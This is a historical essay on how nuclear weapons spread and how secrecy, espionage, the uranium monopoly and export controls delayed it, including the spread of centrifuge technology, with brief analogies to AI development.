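# When the spread of a weapon can still be prevented: nuclear history, other arms races and AI

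## What prevention means, and how the bomb spread from one state to nine

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the ability to make them, to states or groups that lack them. It began in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the first American test. Today nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

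Only nine states have the bomb after eight decades, although it reached a second state in just four years and so looked impossible to contain. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, points out in Asterisk that nuclear weapons are the exception among the inventions of their time. Jet engines, radar and electronic computers date from the same decade and are now everywhere. Lack of ability explains only part of the difference, since some two dozen countries have a degree of nuclear latency, meaning they have the plants and skills to make a bomb but haven't made one. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it.

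A count of attempts partly supports him. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) found that 31 countries had at least explored a weapons programme, 17 had launched one and ten had ended up with deliverable weapons. (Another published summary of the paper gives 16 launches.) So about twice as many countries dropped out before launching a programme as after. These numbers don't explain why they dropped out, but they suggest that "too late" means something quite different for a possible tenth nuclear state than it did for the first rival.

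### Three different things to prevent

Stopping the bomb could mean keeping it from being invented, keeping a rival from matching it, or keeping it from spreading to many states.

There was very little time to stop the invention. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, in December 1938. Within about a week of hearing the news, three physicists in different places (Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer) each saw that fission might set off a chain reaction. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives this chronology. Small programmes followed in the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan. Stopping the invention would have required action in all five countries at once, before most officials had heard of the subject, and three of the countries would soon be at war with the other two.

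Stopping a rival is a contest with one government, usually the one with the most to fear from the first builder. The relevant measure in this case is the lead, the time between the first builder's success and the next builder's. The American lead over the Soviet Union was four years.

When the aim is to stop the bomb spreading to many states, most of the governments involved have less at stake, and some depend on a nuclear power for their defence. Failure is also partial, since a tenth nuclear state would not undo the restraint of all the others. Robichaud notes in Asterisk that only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired the bomb after India's test in 1974. The Soviet test in 1949 does not prove that restraint is hopeless, nor does today's short list of nuclear states prove that the American monopoly could have lasted.

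Each way of stopping the spread has its own window, the period in which it can work. Air strikes on reactors, like Israel's in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, are possible only once there is a reactor to hit. A promise of military protection in exchange for staying non-nuclear can work only while a government is still undecided. These windows open and close at different times, so there is no single date when it became too late for all of them.

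### Prevention and delay

Prevention means that a state never gets the weapon, while delay means that it gets the weapon later than it otherwise would have. Nobody can tell the two apart at the time, because a state without a bomb this year may build one in fifteen years.

Delay can also become prevention if another event ends the programme in the meantime. The German wartime programme did most of its reactor experiments with uranium and moderator (the material that slows neutrons down) in layers, a poor arrangement. It did not try a lattice until February 1945. According to Ord, the lattice brought it very close to a self-sustaining reaction, but Allied troops overran the project a few weeks later. The German physicists faced no insurmountable barrier, but they were too slow to achieve the reaction before the war ended.

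The other argument for delay is that it gives rules time to become stronger. According to Robichaud's history in Asterisk, the 1968 nonproliferation treaty started out weak. France, China, India, Israel and several other states were outside it, and inspectors could look only where a state let them. A stronger system took about three decades to develop, and India's test and the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret programme helped bring it about. If a dozen more states had built bombs in the 1950s, there would have been much less left to protect by the time the rules had any force.

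This argument is reasonable, but it rests on one case, and the time gained did little to restrain the states that already had the bomb. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

### Why the material is harder than the design

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can be used in a bomb, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which can't. The two are chemically identical, so no chemical process can separate them, and the wartime plants had to use the tiny difference in their weight. Ord puts the cost of this separation at about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Once there was enough enriched uranium, building the bomb was comparatively easy, because the weapon works by firing one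 piece of uranium at another down a gun barrel.

Ord divides the work into "insight" and "grind". Insight is sudden progress by very talented people, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is steady progress that takes large amounts of money or ordinary labour. The American budget went overwhelmingly to grind. Oak Ridge, the site of the uranium plants, took 60 percent of the money and Hanford, where the plutonium came from, took 20 percent. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, took 4 percent. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. Ord cautions that spending understates the part insight played. Scientists were cheap to hire, but good ones were very scarce, and no government could have produced many more during the war.

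Early British estimates show that physicists had a fair idea of the bomb but almost no idea of the factory needed to make it. In July 1941, four years before Hiroshima, a British government committee known as MAUD predicted a bomb containing 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much, though it would have worked with less, and its explosion was about four times larger than the committee expected. The committee also thought that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times that.

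The distinction matters for proliferation because an insight can be passed on in a document, but each new state has to repeat most of the grind. By October 1945 the Soviet Union had a very detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, but it didn't test its own bomb until almost four years later. The historian Wellerstein, in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, identifies the supply of raw materials as the main limit on that first Soviet bomb.

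Plutonium is easier to produce than bomb-grade uranium but harder to make into a weapon. A reactor makes it from the common uranium-238, and chemists can separate it from the uranium because it is a different element, which is why Hanford cost a third of what Oak Ridge did. The weapon is harder because a gun is too slow for plutonium, so explosives have to crush a ball of it inward from all sides at once. Ord doubts that the Americans could have managed this "implosion" in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. The design was therefore harder than the material for the first plutonium bomb, but the material was harder for later states, because the design already existed and could leak. Proliferation concerns those later states, so the claim that material is the constraint still holds for it.

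Wellerstein reports that those who have studied nuclear terrorism generally conclude that a well-organised and well-financed group could conceivably get a bomb, but only by obtaining fissile material from a state that already had some.

Fissile material is therefore the classic chokepoint, an input that is necessary, scarce and held by few suppliers. It also helps outsiders estimate the size of arsenals. Kristensen and Korda base their estimates partly on how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium each state has probably produced. Analysts use "breakout time" to mean how long a state with nuclear latency would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon once it decided to.

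New techniques can make a chokepoint easier to pass, though. During the war, American, British and Soviet engineers all gave up on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium isotopes by weight. Small teams later made it work with fairly minor changes, and by Ord's account it was about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Centrifuge plants can also be small and hard to detect. A modest insight therefore removed much of the work of enriching uranium, and some of the protection against the bomb's spread that this work had provided.

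### The record, state by state

The dates in the first table come from Wellerstein and from the Arms Control Association's reference page *Nuclear Weapons*, last reviewed in March 2026. South Africa is in the table because it is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six, according to *Arsenal and Missile Types*, a country profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

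| State | First test, or first weapons | Years after the first US test | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | Used two bombs against Japan in August 1945 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | 4 | |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 7 | Had taken part in the Manhattan Project |
| France | 1960 | 15 | |
| China | 1964 | 19 | Had Soviet technical help until the two states fell out |
| Israel | 1960s | about 20 | Has never confirmed that it has weapons |
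| India | 1974 | 29 | Called the 1974 test peaceful; tested again in 1998 |
| South Africa | 1980s | about 40 | Halted its programme in 1989 and dismantled its weapons |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 53 | Probably had weapons well before the test |
| North Korea | 2006 | 61 | Announced its withdrawal from the nonproliferation treaty in 2003 |

This count excludes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine because they inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and returned them to Russia. The first five states acquired the bomb over 19 years and the next five over another 42. No state has acquired it since 2006, although governments in the early 1960s expected many more nuclear states.

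Ord's second table covers the first five nuclear powers and adds two later weapons. A fusion bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off a much larger one. An intercontinental ballistic missile can carry a warhead from one continent to another. The figures in brackets are the number of years after the American date.

| | United States | Soviet Union | United Kingdom | France | China |
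|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 (4) | 1952 (7) | 1960 (15) | 1964 (19) |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 (1) | 1957 (5) | 1968 (16) | 1967 (15) |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 (1) | 1968 (9) | 1985 (26) | 1971 (12) |

Some of these entries need qualification. The Soviet test of 1953 drew most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union did not test a true fusion bomb until 1955, so the lag was three years. Britain's missiles of 1968 were Polaris missiles bought from the United States, so that figure reflects the alliance more than British engineering. The missile dates probably refer to deployment, since the Soviet Union flew a rocket of that range in 1957.

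Even with those corrections, the main rival was never more than four years behind. States that had the fission bomb also got the fusion bomb fairly soon, within three years in China's case and eight in France's. Keeping a state from its first fission bomb therefore also kept it from the fusion bomb.

The long lags, however, combine the time a state needed to build a bomb with the time it spent not trying, so they are not a measure of difficulty. France was a leader in nuclear physics in the 1940s, but according to Wellerstein it had a serious reactor programme only by the mid-1950s, and it tested a bomb in early 1960. Most of its fifteen-year lag had passed before the serious effort began. Similarly, China's interest in the bomb began with its confrontations with the United States in the 1950s.

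### What makes a what-if worth arguing

Any claim about how long a measure delayed a rival is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had one decision been different. To say that a policy delayed a rival by two years is to say when the rival would have succeeded without it. Historians are often wary of counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), a volume edited by the political scientists Tetlock and Belkin, argues that nobody can draw causal conclusions from history without them. Tetlock and Belkin thought the field lacked standards for telling plausible conjectures from implausible ones.

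Three tests matter most for arguments about prevention. The claim should depend on one small change to the past, because the more we alter, the less we can infer from the historical record about what would have followed. The change should be a decision that someone really considered at the time. And there should be evidence of how those it was meant to influence would have responded.

One claim is that Germany could have had a bomb if its physicists had asked in 1942 for a project on the American scale. This is more plausible than it sounds. By April 1942 the physicists had shown a net gain of neutrons in an experimental reactor, three months before the Americans did, and Ord notes that Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. The claim also requires only a small change, a single request, so it passes the first test. It fails the second because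 the physicists never made the case, and Werner Heisenberg, their leading figure, realised only after the war that the neutron result would have supported it. It does badly on the third, which concerns the response to such a request, as the armaments minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler saw little profit in the matter.

Evidence about a rival is usually the hardest to get, since it tends to be in the rival's own archives. Wellerstein writes that Soviet records opened after the Cold War showed that administrators did not fully trust what their spies had sent and made their own scientists work it out again. For decades before that, stolen American secrets had seemed the obvious explanation for how quickly the Soviets built the bomb.

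## Keeping a discovery secret before the weapon exists

Secrecy can start earlier than any other way of stopping a weapon's spread, because it only requires people to agree not to publish. The physicist Leo Szilard began trying to keep the atomic bomb secret before anyone knew how one would work.

### Szilard's campaign

Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany for London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one neutron could make a nucleus release two, those two could release four, and so on, giving off an enormous amount of energy. He told few people, applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reports that Szilard warned the British government of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

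In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian Wellerstein told Katja Grace that Szilard mainly wanted the patent to interest the British military in paying for research. The military wasn't interested, and had some reason not to be, since the patent relied on a nuclear process that nobody had observed. According to Ord, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea independently in 1934, so the patent didn't give Britain sole possession of it.

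In 1935 Szilard proposed that laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results privately instead of publishing them. He predicted that people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his proposed chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Some also suspected that he was after money.

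The discovery of fission changed this. When the news reached Szilard in New York in January 1939, he saw that a chain reaction would depend on whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, and how many. By the time he reached Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, Fermi had seen the possibility too, but his response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent and thought it was cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was cautious to assume it would happen.

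On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team he expected to look for the same neutrons. He said he might send a cable if the Americans agreed to keep quiet. Two days later Fermi told Joliot-Curie in a letter that he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and on 18 March they reported in the journal *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

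The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi still believed publication was a basic part of scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay publication.

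When Fermi and Szilard heard about the French article, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought the French would have to agree to secrecy, because the Americans could read French results without sharing their own. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

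Meanwhile Szilard's friends worked on a plan to delay publication. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled it to Hans Halban, a friend on the French team. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made a discovery first, but editors would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. The French team was the main group that had not agreed.

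Weart gives several reasons for their refusal. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. His team expected nuclear power to come long before nuclear bombs, and it needed to be first with discoveries to raise money for that work. The French also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them more. Finally, they thought the secret was already out, because an American news service had reported in February that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. Szilard cabled to explain that those neutrons appeared seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction, but Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish. Pegram then gave up, and the Columbia papers appeared as well.

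On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. German officials had held a secret meeting on fission by 29 April, and a War Office project followed at once. George Thomson warned the British government and began his own experiments. The French work may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences, though Weart is less sure of this.

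A French agreement would probably have delayed all this only by months. The counterfactual is a fairly good one because it changes a single decision, which Joliot-Curie really considered, and the German letters show how people responded to publication. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the crucial experiment, so the secret could have lasted for a while. But Otto Hahn had discovered fission in Berlin, and the French were sure that German physicists understood what a chain reaction would mean. Even a delay of months might have been useful, since French, British and German scientists all stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September.

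### The papers that stayed unpublished

American journals still published openly after September 1939. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, and he asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing it. He also let the American government know that he would publish unless it took an interest in the work. The government did little to help with secrecy. At an April meeting of its uranium committee, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

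Physicists withheld their findings one paper at a time. A reactor's moderator must absorb very few neutrons, and in the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs extremely few. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when Pegram made the same request. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper in which he had worked out that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Szilard's reply hinted at an official policy of withholding papers, though no such policy existed, and Turner held his paper back.

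On 15 June the *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Its discoverers, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, had not seen the connection with fission. Other physicists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote on his own initiative to journal editors, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing. Authors would get full credit and the original date when their papers appeared. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, more than a year before the United States entered the war. The fall of France helped by changing the minds of many physicists who had opposed censorship.

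In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls kept perhaps the most important number out of print, the amount of uranium a bomb would need. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, had published an estimate of 44 tons of natural uranium oxide, or 13 tons inside a shell that reflected neutrons back. Frisch and Peierls calculated in February 1940 that a pound or two of separated uranium-235 might be enough, and they sent the result to the British government instead of a journal.

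The table below shows how Germany and the Soviet Union fared with four ideas whose discoverers kept them out of print. The dates come mostly from Ord. A "lattice" is an arrangement of uranium lumps spaced through the moderator. The "fast-neutron bomb" is the kind that works, because with slow neutrons the uranium would blow itself apart before much of it had split.

| Idea | First reached | Germany | Soviet Union |
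|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice reactor | United States, July 1939 | First tried it in February 1945 | Found it in 1943, after spies reported on Western reactors |
| Fast-neutron uranium bomb | Britain, February 1940 | Apparently never considered it | Worked it out independently |
| Graphite as moderator | United States, spring 1940 | Rejected it after a measurement in January 1941 | Measured it correctly and published in 1940 |
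| Plutonium for bombs | United States, May 1940 | Worked it out in July 1940 | Learned of it from spies in March 1943 |

Weart thinks Turner's paper could have given the Germans an essential clue, but they reached the same idea within about two months, so withholding the paper gained little against them. The Soviet Union took almost three years, even though the neptunium article was in print the whole time. Its physicists apparently took no notice of the article until spies told them about plutonium.

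### Whether the silence on graphite misled Germany

The largest effect claimed for Szilard's campaign concerns graphite. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how readily German graphite absorbed neutrons. Bothe obtained a diffusion length (roughly how far a slow neutron gets before it is absorbed) of 35 centimetres. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the correct value as about 50. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project came to depend on heavy water from Norway, where Allied bombers and saboteurs repeatedly cut off the supply. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's number for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Werner Heisenberg blamed Bothe's measurement when an interviewer asked him about graphite in 1967.

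*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), by Park, Herzele and Koeth, argues that Bothe was right about the graphite Germany had, contrary to the usual story that he left air gaps between his graphite bricks and overlooked traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. German manufacturers made graphite from coal, which left more boron in it, while American manufacturers could use petroleum coke. *An Early History of Heavy Water* says Bothe had tested the purest carbon he could get, electrographite from Siemens. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, from EPJ H, the journal that published the 2024 study, adds that both sides were still using incorrect values for carbon in 1942.

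Ord writes that the American silence probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water, but he gives a reason for doubt in a footnote. Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. This is about the closest thing to a historical test of Ord's claim, and it counts against the claim. A measurement published by Fermi might have attracted more attention and led the Germans to suspect impurities in their graphite. But they would still have needed to produce very pure graphite on a large scale (the American programme used about 2,000 tonnes). The silence therefore probably made little difference, and the German project was far behind for other reasons too.

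### How the secrets got out

Soviet physicists realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals. Ord sees no obvious way the United States could have prevented this.

Spies gave the Soviet Union the details. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, about two months after the British committee completed it. American scientists learned its contents only at about the same time, because Lyman Briggs, chairman of the American uranium committee, had filed his copy away without showing it to them.

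In March 1943 the Soviet project learned from its spies that a reactor could run on natural uranium. Its physicists had wrongly ruled this out because they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator. The project learned of implosion in March 1945. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, described the explosive lenses in September, and Klaus Fuchs's detailed account of the bomb followed in October. One Soviet estimate put the total material from spies at 10,000 typed pages. Recruiters seldom offered money. They had more success appealing to the good of the world, which was easier while the Soviet Union and the United States were allies.

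The American government released a great deal itself. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected its scientists to talk once they went home after the war. He commissioned a public history to mark the line between what they could discuss and what they couldn't. The government published it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The history, by Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), covered isotope separation, reactors and the production of plutonium, but left out implosion. (It also counts Fermi among the physicists who stirred up the early efforts at secrecy, which makes them sound more united than they were.)

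The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Manhattan Project had meant to keep this secret, so the second edition left it out. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb was possible, and no censor could make that secret again. Ord compares the earlier uncertainty to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything. A government could spend a fortune on a bomb and find that it had spent too little, or that no amount would have been enough. After August 1945 that risk was much smaller, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

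### What espionage was worth

Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The upper figure comes from the historian Richard Rhodes, who bases it mainly on when Soviet physicists learned that plutonium could fuel a bomb. They learned this in March 1943. Rhodes assumes that without spying they would have learned it 29 months later, in August 1945, when the Smyth Report was published.

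This assumption may be wrong. German and British physicists had both worked out the idea by early 1941, so Soviet physicists might have done so before 1945. Having the idea earlier also saves less time if a shortage of raw materials is delaying the project. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific head, thought that uranium seized in Germany had brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. The estimate of one to two years is therefore plausible but uncertain.

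Ord also estimates that even a project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas within two months to two years of each breakthrough. The MAUD report took two months to reach Moscow. News of plutonium took about two years from its isolation in early 1941, or almost three from Turner's paper. Ord acknowledges that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including a spy network built before the war and many communist sympathisers abroad, but he expects spying to remain effective. He infers that AI developers cannot leave safety research until just before a breakthrough, because rivals would be close behind. But the Soviet bomb came four years after the American one, so an idea can leak long before a rival can use it.

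### Whether secrecy was worth it

In 2015 Grace completed a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. She concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, meaning on average across the ways events might have gone, but that this may have mattered little in the end (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Ord gives Szilard more credit for keeping the graphite and plutonium papers out of print, but he thinks the atomic scientists' efforts as a whole did not obviously do good. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Ord as more sceptical about secrecy than Grace. They differ partly because Grace was assessing physicists' efforts to keep their findings from Germany, which did little spying, while Ord's doubts come from the Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project.

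Wellerstein argues that the campaign was important because it got physicists used to reviewing papers for security, a practice that gradually became the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The people who set up the reviews thought they would be temporary.

Bohr had a more basic objection. He believed that science had to be completely open to rise above national disputes, and he later argued for telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was used. He worried that secrecy increases rivalry, because governments that can't see each other's work tend to prepare for the worst. The American and British programmes began largely from fear of a German project whose progress they couldn't see. Albert Einstein, who had signed Szilard's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the bomb, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

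Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, wrote to President Truman in September 1945 that the Russians would learn a good deal through espionage while the Americans learned little in return, and that Washington could not keep science from Russia without keeping it from most American scientists. Szilard had met this problem in 1940, when Briggs at first wanted to exclude him and Fermi from a meeting about their own work because the matter was secret. Secrecy also hampered the side that kept it when American scientists lost time while the MAUD report sat in Briggs's files, though none of this shows that openness would have prevented an arms race.

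### When secrecy has to start

In 1935 nobody could have said which results to withhold, and by April 1939 it was too late to withhold the most important one. The French announced the release of neutrons about two months after news of fission became public. Szilard spent part of that time in bed and much of the rest waiting to send a cable he had told the French to expect. To keep a basic discovery secret, scientists would need to agree to do so before it is made, when most of them see no reason to. Even then, a single capable laboratory can end the secrecy by publishing.

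Engineering details are easier to protect than a scientific discovery, because fewer people know them and a rival cannot work them all out from theory. They can stay secret from the start of the project until a spy, a defector or an official history reveals them. The fact that a weapon is feasible stays secret only until others learn that someone has set one off. By the end of 1945 the Soviet government knew that the bomb worked and had a detailed description of one, but it was still short of uranium.

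## Withholding raw materials and equipment

The Soviet shortage of uranium was what General Groves had wanted. During the war he had set out to buy up the world's supply.

### The Combined Development Trust

Groves first had to find out where the uranium was. Staff on a secret survey, the Murray Hill Area Project, went through tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and gathered information on more than fifty countries. In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy ore and mining rights. He wanted it to supply the Manhattan Project and keep ore from the Soviet Union. To hide the spending from Congress, the project ran the money through Groves's personal bank account, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials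 program* puts his deposits at $37.5 million between 1944 and 1947.

The Trust's main target was the Belgian Congo. It bought about 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide ore there in 1944, and in 1945 the Belgian government granted it exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine. Brazil and the Netherlands agreed the same year to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union. (A reactor can turn thorium into a fissile form of uranium.)

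Groves reported on the results to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, in a letter of 3 December 1945. The table gives his estimates.

| Uranium | Share held by the Trust's countries | Who held the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | Not stated |
| Large deposits of lower grade, ready for early commercial use | 60% (South Africa) | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits, usable in ten years or more if cost did not matter | 35% (United States and India) | Soviet Union and Argentina |

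Groves's 97 percent was a share of the output of countries that already had working mines, though the museum presents it as a share of all the world's uranium ore. Ord's figure is about 90 percent of high-grade ore. The Trust held much less of the low-grade ore, which is plentiful, and Ord thinks this made lasting control impossible.

Groves also told Patterson that the Trust could never control all the ore. He wasn't very worried, because he thought Russia could probably use its inferior ore only if it completely disregarded the cost, which Stalin's government more or less did.

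A bomb programme also needs very little of the world's uranium, so even a nearly complete monopoly could fail to prevent one. Groves assumed that 100 tons of uranium and thorium was the smallest practical working stock, a fraction of what the Trust had bought from the Congo in one year.

### Where the Soviet Union found its ore

Kurchatov estimated that the uranium Soviet forces seized in Germany saved about a year, but the programme needed more. Most of the early ore came from Czechoslovakia and from East Germany, where the main mines were in Saxony. The Trust could not buy ore in either country. Soviet geologists also found promising deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan, but these were so remote that it took years to build what the mines needed. By 1948 the Soviet Union was mining enough uranium for an industrial-scale programme, and it tested a bomb the next year, although Groves had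 told Congress to expect a wait of twenty years.

*Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites a history by Michael Gordin as saying that 40 percent of the world's known uranium reserves lay inside the Soviet Union. That is hard to reconcile with the Soviet program's early dependence on German and Czech ore. The figure may include deposits that geologists hadn't found in 1945, or that nobody could yet mine.

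The Trust probably delayed the Soviet project less than the ore shortage did. If one captured stock could save a year, lack of ore was clearly holding the project back. But the Americans needed Congolese ore for their own bombs, and Belgium was unlikely to supply Stalin anyway. The Trust could only have caused a delay by buying ore that the Soviet Union could otherwise have got, and there is little evidence that it did.

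The episode suggests that a chokepoint generally lasts until others find a substitute, and that denying them the material prompts them to look for one. In this case the substitute was worse ore at a higher price, and finding enough of it took about three years from the end of the war. It is harder to show that denial prompted the search, since Hiroshima alone would have led the Soviet Union to look for uranium. State Department records show that Groves warned the Anglo-American committee overseeing the Trust of a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium, but Hiroshima could also explain that trend.

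### From ore to equipment

Governments later tried to withhold the equipment for turning uranium into fissile material. They began in earnest in 1974, when India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. That year a group of exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear goods. Selling anything on the list triggers a requirement that the buyer accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The main exporters also began meeting as the London Club, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are voluntary, and members apply them through their own export laws.

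Brazil's nuclear programme may have done more to bring this about than India's test, which usually gets the credit. Myron Kratzer, who handled nuclear energy at the State Department in 1975, recalled in an interview with R. Scott Kemp that Brazil's programme had been the main impetus and that the Indian test served mainly to conclude talks already under way. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), cites the interview in his chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Sokolski.

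The campaign against plutonium had some success. The United States gave up reprocessing, the chemical step that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and urged others to do the same. Several countries left reprocessing plants unfinished. Suppliers also promoted reactors poorly suited to making weapons-grade plutonium.

But those reactors run on enriched uranium, which in the 1950s and 1960s came almost entirely from the United States and the Soviet Union. Countries that didn't want to depend on either began looking for ways to enrich uranium themselves. In 1973 the United States feared that demand would outgrow its capacity and briefly stopped taking orders, which gave them another reason to become self-sufficient. This history is better evidence that denial prompts a search for substitutes than the uranium monopoly is, because the governments said they were building centrifuges to avoid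 dependence. Kemp suspects that many of them also wanted the option of a bomb.

### How the centrifuge got out

By then the design had already spread. German and Austrian prisoners of war had helped Soviet scientists perfect a simple gas centrifuge by 1953, and they took the principles home in 1956. In 1958 the United States hired one of them, Gernot Zippe, to rebuild the machine in America. The Atomic Energy Commission doubted that his design had much future and found it awkward to classify a foreigner's work, so it made his reports public.

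The US Atomic Energy Commission changed its policy on centrifuge research in 1960. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show that the Secretary of State and the commission's chairman worked with European allies to put further research under secrecy and export controls. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) points out that the key advances had come from non-Americans working outside the United States. The new rules therefore restricted American researchers more than their competitors in Europe. Within a decade nine countries had successful centrifuge programmes, and most of the new ones were based on Zippe's published reports.

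Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries to ask whether technology controls could still work. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. His chapter in Sokolski's volume gives these counts:

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
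| Countries that acquired centrifuges | 20 |
| Started with small, simple machines | 17 |
| Developed a machine good enough for weapons without foreign help | 14 |
| Average time to a basic machine ready for mass production | 25 months, give or take 11 |

The early American and British programmes never had more than fifteen technical staff, who started with no relevant experience and the sort of tools found in a college workshop. Each programme took about fifteen months. Australia's programme was the slowest of the independent ones, at almost six years, but it never had more than six people.

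Kemp estimates that about 5,000 of these simple centrifuges can produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one implosion bomb or half of a gun-type bomb. A workshop making 20 a day would finish them in about a year with 15 to 30 workers, who need not be skilled, since the British hired milkmen for such work. A German firm offered a comparable centrifuge in 1959 for the equivalent of $1,800 in 2012 money, so 5,000 would cost about $9 million, not counting the building, pipes and controls. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), a blog post citing Kemp's article, puts the cost of a whole plant at $20 million and says it would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

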